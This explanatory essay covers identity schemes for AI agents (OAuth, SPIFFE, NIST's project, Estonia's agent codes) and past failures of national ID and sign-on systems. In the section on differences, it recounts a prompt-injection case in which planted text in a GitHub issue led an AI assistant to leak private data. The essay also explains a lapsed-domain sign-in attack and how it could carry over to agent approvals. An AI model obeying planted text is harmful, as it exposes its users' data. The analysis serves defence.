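# AI agent identity: lessons from national ID, certificate authorities and single sign-on

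## How identity systems work and what AI agents change

An identity system lets one party check who another is before dealing with them. Passports do this at borders, certificates do it for websites, and a "sign in with Google" button does it for online accounts. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as calling online services or making purchases, with limited human supervision. Operators of the services it contacts want to know whose agent it is and what it may do. Governments (including those of the United States, Estonia and China), standards bodies and companies are building identity schemes for agents, largely from parts designed for people and websites. Those parts have a long record of failures, including forged certificates, stolen login tokens and ID rules that cut people off from services. Only some of these failures will carry over to agents.

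### Identification, authentication and authorisation

When a woman collects a parcel from the post office, she first gives her name. This is identification, a claim to be a particular person. The clerk then tests the claim by comparing her face with the photograph in her passport, which is authentication. Finally, the clerk reads the label to decide whether she may take the parcel, which is authorisation. Each step can happen without the others. A genuine passport does not entitle her to a stranger's parcel, and a cloakroom attendant hands a coat to whoever has the ticket without asking for a name.

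When a woman shows her passport to collect a parcel from the post office, her name is an identifier, the passport is a credential, and the passport office is its issuer. The post office is the relying party because it relies on the issuer's work. If she sends a neighbour with a signed note instead, she is the principal, the note is a delegation, and its limits ("one parcel, today only") are its scope. If she rings the post office to cancel the note, that is revocation.

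An AI agent is in the same position as the neighbour. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), a consultant's reflections on a recent internet standards meeting, points out that knowing which software is making a request reveals little about whether to grant it. A service can also sometimes confirm that an agent has permission without learning who gave it.

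### Key pairs and signatures

A computer across a network cannot look at a person's face as a clerk can, so online systems use a key pair, which is two linked numbers. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone may have the public key and use it to check those signatures.

In RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes still in use, the holder's software picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n together with a number e. It keeps secret a number d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To sign a message, the software uses a public formula to reduce it to a short fingerprint h, then computes the signature s = h^d mod n, the remainder when h^d is divided by n. Anyone can check the signature by computing h from the message and seeing whether it equals s^e mod n.

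For example, the small primes p = 3 and q = 11 give n = 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. The pair e = 3 and d = 7 works because their product, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. A fingerprint of 4 yields the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and the check gives 16^3 mod 33 = 4. A forger needs d, and finding d means splitting n into its primes. This is easy for 33, but no published method can do it on existing computers for the 617-digit products in common use.

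To log in with a key pair, the holder signs a fresh random number sent by the relying party. The private key never leaves the holder's machine, so an eavesdropper can't reuse what they intercept, whereas a password is sent to the service at each login. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key made it, but it doesn't show how many copies of the key exist or who the signer is, so something else has to tie the key to a name.

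### Three systems that tie a holder to a name

A national ID register starts with a civil record. The state enters each resident once, usually at birth or on immigration, assigns a unique number, and issues a card that links the number to a face or a set of fingerprints. Banks, clinics and employers accept the card instead of investigating each person's identity themselves. Some states, including Estonia, also put key pairs on the card's chip so that holders can log in and sign documents online. The system depends on the body, since a person has one face and cannot lend it out. But the web has identified things without bodies for decades, so *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) overstates the point when it calls this bodily continuity the anchor of every major identity system.

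The web's certificate system identifies sites by domain name, such as example.org. A site's owner generates a key pair and applies to a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that checks whether the applicant controls the domain and then signs a certificate, a file that binds the name to the public key. When a browser connects, the server sends this certificate and signs some fresh data with its private key. The browser checks the server's signature against the certificate, and the certificate's signature against a list of authorities that came with the browser or operating system. Browser and operating system makers choose the listed authorities through their root programs. Together, the keys, certificates, issuers and rules form a public key infrastructure (PKI). Any listed authority can generally issue a certificate for any domain, so a break-in at one of them, such as the Dutch firm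 DigiNotar in 2011, endangers sites that never did business with it.

Single sign-on moves login checks to one place. An employee logs in with an identity provider, such as her company's directory. When she opens another service, it sends her browser to the provider, which confirms the login and returns a signed token containing her identifier, the name of the intended service and an expiry time. The service checks the signature and lets her in without handling her password. The usual protocol is OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth 2.0. OAuth itself lets a user grant an app limited access to an account, such as permission to read a calendar but not change it. The app receives an access token that carries this scope. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone holding them can use.

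### What agents use today

Most agents have no identity of their own. In an industry survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identity holders in their own right, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. An API key is a long random string that a service gives to a customer, whose programs send it with every request, and anyone who has the string can use it. The survey figures are second-hand, but Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, describe similar habits in *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026. They report that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that individuals commonly give agents their own logins. *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kalyanasundaram, explains that an agent using a person's login has all that person's permissions, however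 small its task, and that every log records its actions under that person's name.

OAuth tokens are better because they expire and carry a scope. An extension called token exchange can produce a token that names both the user and the agent, so a service can identify who delegated and who is acting. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, uses OAuth to control access.

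Some companies also identify agents the way they identify other programs in their data centres, using SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). When a process requests a credential, a helper program on its machine checks which system account the process runs under, which software image it started from and which cloud machine it is on. If these details match an entry the operator registered beforehand, the process gets a short-lived certificate or token. A rogue process on the same machine therefore cannot get another's credential simply by requesting it. Kalyanasundaram notes that SPIFFE does not establish on whose behalf a process acts or with what consent.

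### The NIST project

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how organisations can apply existing identity standards to AI agents. It was published in February 2026 by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security set-ups from commercial products. Access systems would have to distinguish agents from people, tie each agent to the user it serves, control its rights, log its actions and trace the data that went into its decisions. The candidate standards include OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, MCP and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts across systems.

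The proposal covers agents inside an enterprise, where the operator controls both the agent and most of what it touches. It sets aside, for now, outside agents from untrusted sources, the case most like a stranger at the post office counter. Much of the text consists of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or be permanent, and how anyone can grant the least necessary privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do.

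Comments closed on 2 April. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the abstract for a talk on 10 November, reports over 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as planned. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting login and access tokens on 15 September, and the second post in its series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence; the February paper used "AI"), offers a summary of the comments on a new resource hub. The NCCoE still lists the project as soliciting comments, which it now reviews on a rolling basis. The practice guide that Booth and colleagues named as the end product has not yet been published. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*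 (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said federal agencies had no unified way to establish the identity of their own agents.

### Testing whether an old failure carries over

To judge whether a past failure of identity systems will recur with AI agents, one can list the conditions it required and check whether agents meet them more than people or websites did, less, or not at all.

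How a known identity failure carries over to AI agents depends on how well agents meet the conditions that cause it. When a thief steals passwords from a small shop's website, password reuse lets the thief into the customers' email accounts, because people cannot remember many passwords and so pick the same one twice. Software can easily store a thousand different random keys, so this failure eases, unless an operator gives one API key to a whole fleet of agents. Borrowing an ID card requires a borrower who resembles the photograph and an owner willing to do without the card. When someone copies an agent along with its key, the copy matches perfectly and the original keeps working, so that failure worsens. A scanner that cannot read a bricklayer's worn fingertips has no counterpart for software, so that failure does not transfer. A failure recurs when agents meet its conditions about as well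 as earlier holders did.

These four outcomes are the possible transfer verdicts. Each is a forecast by analogy, so it will be unreliable if the list of conditions is wrong. A real incident involving agents is better evidence than the analogy.

### Five differences that matter

An operator can run thousands of copies, or instances, of the same agent at once, and so can a thief who obtains its files. Otsuka and colleagues stress that copies of a model, a software image or an API key are cryptographically indistinguishable, and that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying the key to particular hardware. This makes any rule that assumes one holder per credential unreliable. Flanagan describes a discussion among standards engineers about whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one instance of it.

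Agents are also easy to create, and they can start sub-agents of their own. A population register relies on births being rare and hard to fake, and a limit of one free account per customer works only while new customers are scarce. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities in enterprises, which found 144 machine identities for every human one. That count includes ordinary service accounts and keys as well as agents, so it shows how crowded these systems already are, not how many agents there are.

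Agents also act faster than people. Someone with a stolen bank card can visit a few shops before the bank cancels it, while an agent can send thousands of requests in the same time. Speed can also improve security, because software can fetch a new credential every few minutes, which cardholders would not tolerate. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes short-lived identities for agents partly because older systems were designed for long-lived human accounts.

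The difference with the least precedent is that text can steer an agent. A language model receives its instructions and its working material through the same channel, so a web page or an email can contain words that the agent treats as orders, which engineers call prompt injection. In May 2025, Kalyanasundaram recounts, security researchers planted such text in a public issue (a bug report that anyone can file) on the code-hosting site GitHub. An AI assistant with access to the user's account read it and leaked data from the user's private projects, without anyone having to steal a credential. Kalyanasundaram blames the missing permission boundary around the agent and thinks tokens with narrower permissions would have weakened the attack. That seems right about the damage, though narrower tokens would not have stopped the agent from obeying the text. Con artists manipulate people too, but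 they have to work on each victim separately, while one planted text can manipulate every agent that reads it.

Finally, an agent has no legal standing, so a court cannot fine it as it could fine a person who lends out a passport. Any penalty must fall on a principal, and someone has to identify that principal first. Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. Kalyanasundaram proposes that every organisation assign each agent a liable owner at registration, a person or team who answers for what it does.

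### Extend the old standards or start again

Specialists disagree about how to respond to these differences. NIST, the OpenID Foundation (the non-profit that maintains OpenID Connect) and Kalyanasundaram would extend the existing standards, while Otsuka and colleagues would design agent identity from first principles.

Fisher and Galluzzo argue from the kind of mistakes people are making with agents. Shared logins, keys that never expire and overly broad access have troubled security teams for decades, and remedies exist: short-lived tokens with a narrow scope, valid at one service only, and tokens that are useless without the holder's private key. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, starts from the observation that an agent asking for data is a client application much like any other. OAuth 2.1, the latest version, works well for it when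 one organisation controls both ends and the user is present. South also worries that if each vendor invented its own agent identity system, developers would have to build a separate integration for each, and each system would have its own security holes. Kalyanasundaram adds that OAuth already has one procedure for acting with a user's consent and another for programs that act on their own permissions, while token exchange can narrow authority each time one agent passes work to another. On this view, new mechanisms should be a last resort. The OpenID Foundation maintains some of the standards it wants to keep and Kalyanasundaram works for WSO2, a software vendor, so both have an interest in the outcome, but that does not affect the argument about fragmentation.

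Otsuka and colleagues compare people and agents on what they consist of, how long they persist, how anyone can verify them, and their legal standing. They conclude that an identity system for agents can't be made by "relaxing or extending" the human one. OAuth is designed for a user who is present to consent and a single step from app to service, but agents work long after the user has gone and call services in chains. Their more basic objection is that current methods authenticate a container, such as a token, a certificate or a running process, without checking the model inside, its instructions or what it will do next. The same agent can respond differently to the same input, so verifying what it is doesn't establish how it will act. A reader commenting on the NIST post similarly argued that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

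Someone who favors extending existing identity systems to agents could answer that a passport doesn't predict its bearer's conduct either, and was never meant to. Flanagan leans toward this view, remarking that some of what services want to know about an agent is not, strictly speaking, a question of identity.

The two camps agree on more of the engineering than their slogans suggest. South concedes that OAuth may fall short across organisations, for work that continues without the user, and for agents that serve several people at once. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), in a digest of filings to a separate NIST inquiry on agent security, found a consensus that the agency's digital identity guidelines are the foundation but incomplete for agents. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for production and accept that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well. The remaining dispute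 concerns two pieces that nobody has finished. One is a record of delegation that every service along a chain can verify, for which the extenders can point to token exchange and drafts in progress. The other is a check that an agent's action matches what its principal wanted. South lists automated checking of this kind as an open problem, and Otsuka and colleagues find no existing technology that does it.

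## What an identifier refers to: a person, a program or a running copy

A record of who delegated what to whom depends on what the names in it refer to. A person's name refers to one individual, whom an official can see in person. An agent's name might refer to a program, to one running copy of it, or to the person the agent works for. Anyone who wants to hold someone responsible for the agent's actions has to know which.

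### How Aadhaar ties a number to a body

India's Aadhaar is the largest attempt to give every resident exactly one number. An operator at an enrolment centre enters the applicant's name, address, date of birth and sex, takes a photograph, and scans all ten fingerprints and both irises. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the register, compares the scans with those of everyone already enrolled and issues a random 12-digit number if it finds no match. If it finds one, staff review the case and reject the application if it is a true duplicate. This search, called de-duplication, is much harder than checking a card against its holder, because it takes one comparison for every person in the register.

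UIDAI published error rates in January 2012, when the register it tested held 84 million people. The system wrongly flagged 0.057% of new applicants as duplicates. At a million enrolments a day, staff would have about 570 such cases to review daily. The system missed 0.035% of known duplicates. For 0.14% of people, the fingerprints and irises were too poor for the system to use, so staff had to check those people by other means.

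The false alarm rate grows with the size of the register. If each comparison has a small chance p of wrongly matching two people, an applicant compared with N people has a chance 1 − (1 − p)^N of at least one false match, which is close to N × p when that product is small. From UIDAI's figures, p ≈ 0.00057 / 84,000,000, or about 7 in a trillion. With 1.2 billion people enrolled, the same p gives a false alarm for 0.8% of new applicants, about one in 123. Hans Varghese Mathews estimated one in 121 in the *Economic and Political Weekly* in 2016. Both estimates assume that UIDAI did not change its matching software or thresholds, though it could have.

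India's auditor general found that UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, about 0.04% of those issued. That total excludes duplicates nobody had detected. The auditor also objected to how UIDAI handles children under five. Because their fingerprints are not yet usable, UIDAI gives them a number without biometrics and links it to a parent's number, which leaves no way to show that a child has only one.

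### The Social Security number as name and password

The US government introduced the Social Security number in 1936 to track workers' earnings. Banks, hospitals and universities later adopted it as a filing number because nearly every adult had one. Many also used it as a password, assuming that a caller who could recite the number was its owner. These uses conflict because a password should be secret, but a filing number has to be shared with everyone who keeps a file. In 2017 thieves took the records of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, most of them with Social Security numbers. Stolen Social Security numbers are much harder to change than passwords because the government rarely issues new ones.

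The number was also guessable. Until 2011 its first five digits depended on where and when the government issued it, and by the late 1980s most parents applied for a child's number at birth. In 2009 Alessandro Acquisti and Ralph Gross showed that they could use birthplace and birth date to predict those five digits on the first try for 44% of the people they tested who were born from 1989 to 2003. They could find the whole number within 1,000 tries for 8.5% of the same group.

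Social Security numbers also sometimes failed to identify a single person. In 1938 a wallet maker in Lockport, New York, put a sample card in its wallets with the real number of a secretary, Hilda Schrader Whitcher. The Social Security Administration later counted more than 40,000 people who had given her number as their own.

Estonia uses its eleven-digit personal code in many of the same places without this trouble. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), by a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, explains why. The code appears on invoices and class lists, but a thief can't log in with it alone, because logging in also requires the owner's ID card or phone and its PIN codes. The United States could have published every Social Security number without much harm if banks had never accepted the number as proof of identity.

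### Company domains that change hands

The Social Security Administration does not give a dead person's number to someone else, but a domain owner who stops paying loses the name, and anyone can then buy it.

In January 2025 Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security, a security company, showed that someone who buys a failed startup's domain can use Google sign-in to get into former employees' accounts. He bought one such domain, set up a new Google Workspace account for it, and recreated its former employees' email addresses. The old mailboxes were gone, but "sign in with Google" still let him into the old accounts at the startup's other services, including Slack, Zoom and an HR system. Google's token gave each service the user's email address and company domain, and both matched its records. Ayrey found more than 116,000 domains of failed startups for sale.

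Google's token also includes a fixed number for each Google account, and a newly created account gets a new one. Google tells services to identify users by this number. An engineer at a large service told Ayrey that the number changed in about 0.04% of logins, which would lock out hundreds of real users every week, so the service relied on the email address instead. Google first declined to treat the problem as a flaw, then reopened the report and paid Ayrey a small bounty. It also advised departing companies to close their accounts properly, though a bankrupt startup may have nobody left to do it.

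Every signature in this attack was valid. *SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a design for identifying long-running AI systems, describes this type of error as a core security failure, in which the login succeeds but the system credits it to the wrong holder.

### Four layers of agent identity

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things an agent's identifier could refer to. The first is the model, meaning the trained weights. A fingerprint of the weights can identify it, and two companies running identical weights have the same model however differently their products behave. The second is the agent, a model that someone has configured for a job with standing instructions, a persona and a set of tools. The third is the workload, one running process on one machine, which may exist for only seconds. The fourth is delegated authority, the permission that a person or organisation has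 granted, which any of the other three can carry.

In their view, most weaknesses arise at the agent layer, because an attacker can plant instructions or steal credentials there without touching the model. At the model layer, developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training and intended use, but a service can't use a card to check that it is dealing with the model described.

Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on a model it rents from an AI lab. One day, 1,000 customers each ask for a trip, and the company runs one instance of the agent for each customer. Each instance starts three sub-agents on the same model, for flights, hotels and payment, and gives each one part of the customer's permission.

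| Layer | Count | How the count arises | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | Every process uses the same weights | AI lab |
| Agent | 4 | One booking agent and three kinds of sub-agent | Travel company |
| Workload | 4,000 | 1,000 instances and 3,000 sub-agents | Travel company |
| Delegated authority | 4,000 | 1,000 customers' grants and 3,000 narrower ones | Customers, then the company's instances |

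If the lab updates the weights at noon, the number of models rises to two and the other counts stay the same. If the company runs everything on one API key, the hotel's website registers a single customer.

Each count is useful for a different job. When a malicious web page hijacks one hotel sub-agent, the company needs the workload's identifier to stop that process without interrupting the other 3,999. If the fault is in the hotel sub-agent's instructions, stopping one process is not enough, and the company has to withdraw all 1,000 copies. A customer who changes her mind wants to cancel only her own grant.

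Suppose a hotel sub-agent books a non-refundable room for the wrong month. The customer might have to pay if she gave the wrong dates, or the company if its instructions were careless. The lab is less likely to be liable. A useful record therefore has to connect that one process, out of 4,000, to the three parties who could pay. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia decided a simpler case, in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

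### Which of them should have a name

Legal scholars and engineers have begun to argue over which of these things need identifiers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article by Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, separates "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which distinguishes AIs from one another as units with stable goals of their own. Thin identification is enough for suing the company in the example above. The article argues for thick identification because the law may eventually need to influence AIs directly, which requires telling them apart. It proposes a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AIs would run. The entity could hold property and make contracts, and victims could sue it. But as with any shell company, its owners could leave it too little money to pay them.

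In November 2026, standards engineers discussed a narrower version of the question, whether an OAuth client identifier means a program or one copy of it. They met in a joint session of the OAuth and workload identity groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. An OAuth extension from 2015 already has both a software identifier that all copies share and a client identifier that should vary between copies, but developers often use one client identifier for everything. Flanagan asks what a service needs to know when an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, and answers that it depends on the purpose. Settling liability takes a record of the parties and their authority, while a site that wants to show agents a simpler page may not need to identify anyone.

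SPIFFE, a system that some companies use to identify programs in their data centres, gives each running instance its own key, but in the usual set-up all instances that match one registered entry share a name. Otsuka and colleagues credit SPIFFE with telling thousands of instances apart, but instances that share a name can be told apart only by their keys. An operator who wants 4,000 names has to write more specific entries.

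Two designs from 2026 take nearly opposite positions on how long an identifier should last. Wang and colleagues would give a permanent identifier to any AI system that logs in under its own identity over a long period. It would stay the same while keys, software and running copies changed, and old log entries would keep pointing to it. A program that exists for a single request would get none, since the application behind it can be held accountable instead. By this test the travel company's 3,000 sub-agents need no lasting identities, and perhaps the 1,000 instances don't either. Wang and colleagues' own software only partly implements the design and has gaps in how it attributes past events.

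The other design, *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is intended for agents that are created on demand and move between platforms, so registering each one in advance with a central office suits them badly. Instead, whoever sets up the agent generates a key pair and records an identifier for it on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Issuers then sign statements about what the agent can do. On a test network, the steps took seconds and cost less than a dollar. The security goals cover forged identities and false reports about an agent's state, but they don't include preventing one person from creating a thousand genuine identities, the abuse that Aadhaar's search is meant to catch.

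### Estonia's agent code

Estonia plans to assign identifiers on the person's side of the relationship with an agent. In June 2026 the prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a proposal for "AI ID codes", which his office announced as *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (Estonian Government, 2026). An owner could, for example, limit an agent to viewing data or to preparing a payment up to a set amount, instead of giving it all of her own access.

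Ilves, who says he writes in a personal capacity, described the design under discussion in August. A person would ask for a linked machine identity, a code in the same format as the personal code but from a separate series, probably starting with 9. The state would keep the code in a separate register and bind it to its owner. The code would stand for the owner's machines in general, so she could replace her software every week and keep the same code.

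The plan builds on an existing system of mandates. When an Estonian accountant files a company's taxes, she logs in as herself, and an entry in the tax board's system records who granted the authority, who received it, what it covers and when it ends. Ilves counts at least 191 permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. Each entry links the grantor's code to the recipient's, so software can't receive a mandate until it has a code. If an agent had one, the tax board could see that the agent had filed the return and under whose authority.

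By October the government had narrowed the draft. *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (Daily Baltic, 2026), which relays the public broadcaster ERR, describes a first stage in which individuals can register one agent each and companies have to wait. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, said the codes would not give agents identities of their own, a retreat from the June announcement, at least in wording. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline. Cybernetica, which helped design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of criticism and called the draft incomplete and possibly dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registering an agent does not make it secure. He said the agent also needs a way to log in and sign that is as strong as an ID card, or people who give weak agents broad powers will lower the security of the whole system.

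The cabinet approved the bill anyway on 12 November. It would amend the Public Information Act (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Code for AI*), and Parliament has to pass it before anyone can register a code. According to the Russian-language Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости (*Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026), the stated aim is to show whether a person or an agent performed an action and to make agents' actions safe, controllable and traceable to a person. Supporters called the plan bold, while critics called it a PR stunt.

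Ansper's objection is a strong one against the promise of safety. The code can help with traceability, but only when the owner uses it. An agent that holds its owner's phone and PIN codes still looks exactly like her. If she entrusted the code to several agents, it wouldn't show which one acted, so she would need her own logs.

*Reason Reserve / Aruait* (Estonian Information System Authority) describes a separate project for the services that would receive these agents. The project has a budget of one million euros and runs until April 2028. Its staff are working out how a public service can check whom an agent represents, and when a person must still approve or sign. They distinguish permission to read data from permission to act on it. They have not yet settled the architecture, so a citizen could have an agent code well before most services can handle it.

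### Which of these failures carry over

Aadhaar's matching errors do not carry over to agents, because a computer can compare two public keys without error. But the matching was meant to stop one holder from having several numbers, and that problem gets worse wherever a register numbers agents individually. A person who wants a second Aadhaar number must get past a search with the same ten fingers, while an agent's operator only has to generate another key. Tying keys to hardware would make this more expensive, but operators can rent hardware by the hour. A register that numbers people and attaches agents to them, as Estonia's would, mostly avoids the problem because the state has already registered the people.

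Using an identifier as a secret is less of a problem for software agents than it was for people. Clerks accepted Social Security numbers as proof of identity because callers had nothing better to offer over the phone, whereas software can sign a fresh challenge at every login. API keys do repeat the mistake, since one string both names the customer and proves the customer's identity, but an operator can replace a leaked key in minutes. If Estonia issued agent codes without the strong login that Ansper asks for, and services accepted the code alone, Estonia would fully repeat the mistake made with Social Security numbers.

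Identifier reuse is a worse problem for agents than for people. It requires a name that outlives its holder, a way for someone else to get the name, and a service that still trusts it. Agents meet the first condition more often than people do, since companies launch and abandon them quickly. They also tend to take their names from domains. The November 2025 version of MCP lets an agent's software use a web address as its OAuth client identifier, and services look up the software's details at that address. Whoever buys the lapsed domain of a failed agent company could publish new details there, and a service that stores its users' approvals under that address might apply them to the buyer's software. Ayrey had to recreate former employees' accounts one at a time, but a buyer could inherit the approvals of every customer at once.

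## How ID requirements shut people out

If a state attaches agents to the people on its register, as Estonia plans to do, anyone missing from the register cannot have a recognised agent. A woman may be missing because the enrolment office is a day's journey away or asks for papers she lacks. If she is enrolled, she may still be refused service because a clerk mistyped her birth year or because the scanner at the counter cannot read her fingers. These problems need different remedies. More enrolment offices would help people who live far from one, a quick way to correct records would help people whose details are wrong, and people with worn fingertips need the clerk to accept another proof.

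### Food rations in Jharkhand

India's Public Distribution System supplies subsidised grain through local shops run by licensed dealers. In Jharkhand, one of the country's poorest states, households collected their grain with a ration card until 2016, when the state began to require a fingerprint check against Aadhaar as well. The dealer types the card number into a handheld machine, a member of the household presses a finger on the scanner, and the machine sends the scan over the mobile network to UIDAI, which answers yes or no. Any member named on the ration card can do this, but only if their Aadhaar number is already linked to the card.

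*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) measured the effects. The three economists worked with the state to introduce the machines in random order across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million people. The machines went to 87 sub-districts first, and the other 45 served as the comparison group. The economists surveyed households and compared what they said they had taken home with official records of what the state had sent to the shops. The gap is leakage, mostly grain that dealers sell on the side.

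Checking fingerprints at ration shops did not by itself reduce theft. Few dealers had been inventing customers. Most of the theft came from giving real customers less than they were owed, and a fingerprint shows that a customer came to the shop but not how much food she received. The cost of collecting rations rose by about 17% for the average household, partly because of wasted trips. The 23% of households whose ration cards had no Aadhaar number attached at the start lost more, receiving 10% less food by value.

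From July 2017 the state used the machines' sales records to work out how much grain each shop should have left over, and deducted that amount from the next delivery. A dealer who had already sold the surplus privately now received less than his customers were due. In the sub-districts that had used the machines longest, the value of the food the state sent out fell by about 18%. Roughly four-fifths of that saving came from lower leakage, and the rest came from households getting less food. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

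The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors objected, in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, to summaries that gave the impression of experimental proof that biometric checks had cut leakage. They are right about the design, because the state randomised only the check, which did not cut leakage, and began the deductions everywhere at once. Deliveries fell when the deductions started, so the deductions are the likely cause. But the deductions needed only a record of sales, which a card with a PIN could have supplied without fingerprints.

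Between 2016 and 2018 the state cancelled more than 100,000 ration cards, many of them as supposed fakes. The economists traced a sample of the cancelled cards and found that nearly nine in ten belonged to real households. One family in Simdega district lost its card in 2017 because nobody had linked it to Aadhaar. Their eleven-year-old daughter, Santoshi Kumari, died that September after the family had gone months without rations. Her mother said she had starved, but state officials said she had malaria.

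Biometric ID has also helped the people it was meant for. *Building State Capacity*, by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, reports an earlier randomised trial in Andhra Pradesh that covered 158 sub-districts and 19 million people. The state paid workfare wages and pensions through smartcards that checked the holder's fingerprint. Payments arrived faster and more predictably, and leakage in the workfare programme fell by about two-fifths. Andhra Pradesh kept paying people without a card by the old method, so anyone who couldn't use the new system lost only its convenience. By contrast, Jharkhand allowed some exceptions, such as a one-time code sent to a phone, but normally required a fingerprint before giving out any grain.

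### Why refusals fall on the same people

If a check wrongly rejects 2% of genuine attempts and each person faces it once a month, the chance of passing all twelve checks in a year is 0.98^12, or about 78.5%. The chance of at least one refusal is therefore 21.5%. In a town of 10,000 people, about 2,150 would be refused at least once, and some 1,920 of them exactly once.

That calculation treats each check as independent, but most causes of refusal persist. Years of farm work or bricklaying wear fingerprints down. A village with no mobile signal in March probably has none in April. An old man who lives alone has nobody else on his ration card who can give a fingerprint in his place. An unlinked Aadhaar number leads to refusal every time until someone links it.

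In a second town with the same 2% average, 4% of people fail half their attempts and everyone else always passes. Both towns have 2,400 refusals a year, but in the second they all fall on 400 people, who face six each on average. The difference matters because a family can often borrow grain for one month but not for three. If refusals fall randomly across everyone, the chance of being refused in three given months in a row is 8 in a million, compared with one in eight for the 400.

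An official who sees only that 98% of fingerprint checks succeed can't tell whether the failures are random or keep falling on the same people. Retries can mislead him too. Three tries would almost eliminate random errors, but a worn finger is not much more likely to scan on the third try than on the first.

### Uganda's national card

In Uganda, many people are shut out before any scan because they have no national ID card. The government launched the card, known as Ndaga Muntu, in 2014, largely for national security. Clinics, banks, phone companies and welfare programmes then began to ask for it. *Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021), by the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice and two Ugandan organisations, draws on seven months of interviews with people who had lost out, health and welfare workers, and officials. It estimates that up to a third of adults had no card, and finds that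 women and older people suffered most.

Uganda's grant for older people goes only to those above a set age, so people can also lose the grant if their ID card shows the wrong birth year. Many older Ugandans were born before birth registration was common and have no certificate to prove the correct year. The United Kingdom and Ireland helped fund the grants, as the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice points out, so donors were paying for a benefit that some intended recipients could not claim. During a Covid lockdown, the government used the same ID system to distribute emergency cash, which did not reach people missing from the register, according to Biometric Update's *Millions excluded as Uganda uses national digital ID system*.

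Interviews show how people are refused services, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens. The estimate of a third counts adults without a card, some of whom may never have needed a service that requires one. The Ugandan government has kept the card but loosened some of the rules around it. In March 2021, after campaigners sued, it stopped requiring the card for Covid vaccination. In 2025 it began a national drive to renew expiring cards and enrol millions of people who had none.

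### The Nubians' case in Kenya

Kenya's Nubians descend largely from Sudanese soldiers whom the British army brought to East Africa more than a century ago. For decades, officials have put Nubians and several other minorities through extra vetting when they apply for an identity card at 18, asking for proof such as a grandparent's papers. In January 2019 the government announced the National Integrated Identity Management System, or Huduma Namba, which would gather its identity records in one database. The Nubian Rights Forum and two human rights bodies went to court, arguing that people stuck in vetting would have no papers to enrol with and would lose access to services. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nubian Rights Forum et al. v. the Honourable Attorney General of Kenya* warns that millions of residents could be left without the new ID. The government replied that a single register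 would reduce fraud and duplication and make services easier to reach.

In *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020), the High Court of Kenya accepted that the Huduma Namba digital ID scheme could shut some people out, but didn't think this alone made it unconstitutional. The judges let it proceed on condition that the state first adopt proper regulations, including rules for enrolling people without documents or with poor fingerprints. According to Biometric Update's *Kenya's Huduma Namba digital ID scheme could exclude millions of citizens*, the Forum later accused the government of ignoring that condition and said as many as five million people were at risk of exclusion. Another judge then ordered the government to carry out a data protection assessment before rolling out the cards. By then, the exercise had cost 10.6 billion shillings, according to The Standard's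 *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*.

A successor scheme, Maisha Namba, has drawn similar complaints. Courts have halted it more than once and each time let it resume. In February 2025 President William Ruto ended extra vetting for applicants from Kenya's northern border counties. Redesigning the database could not have removed that barrier, because it came from a rule that required some applicants to prove more than others.

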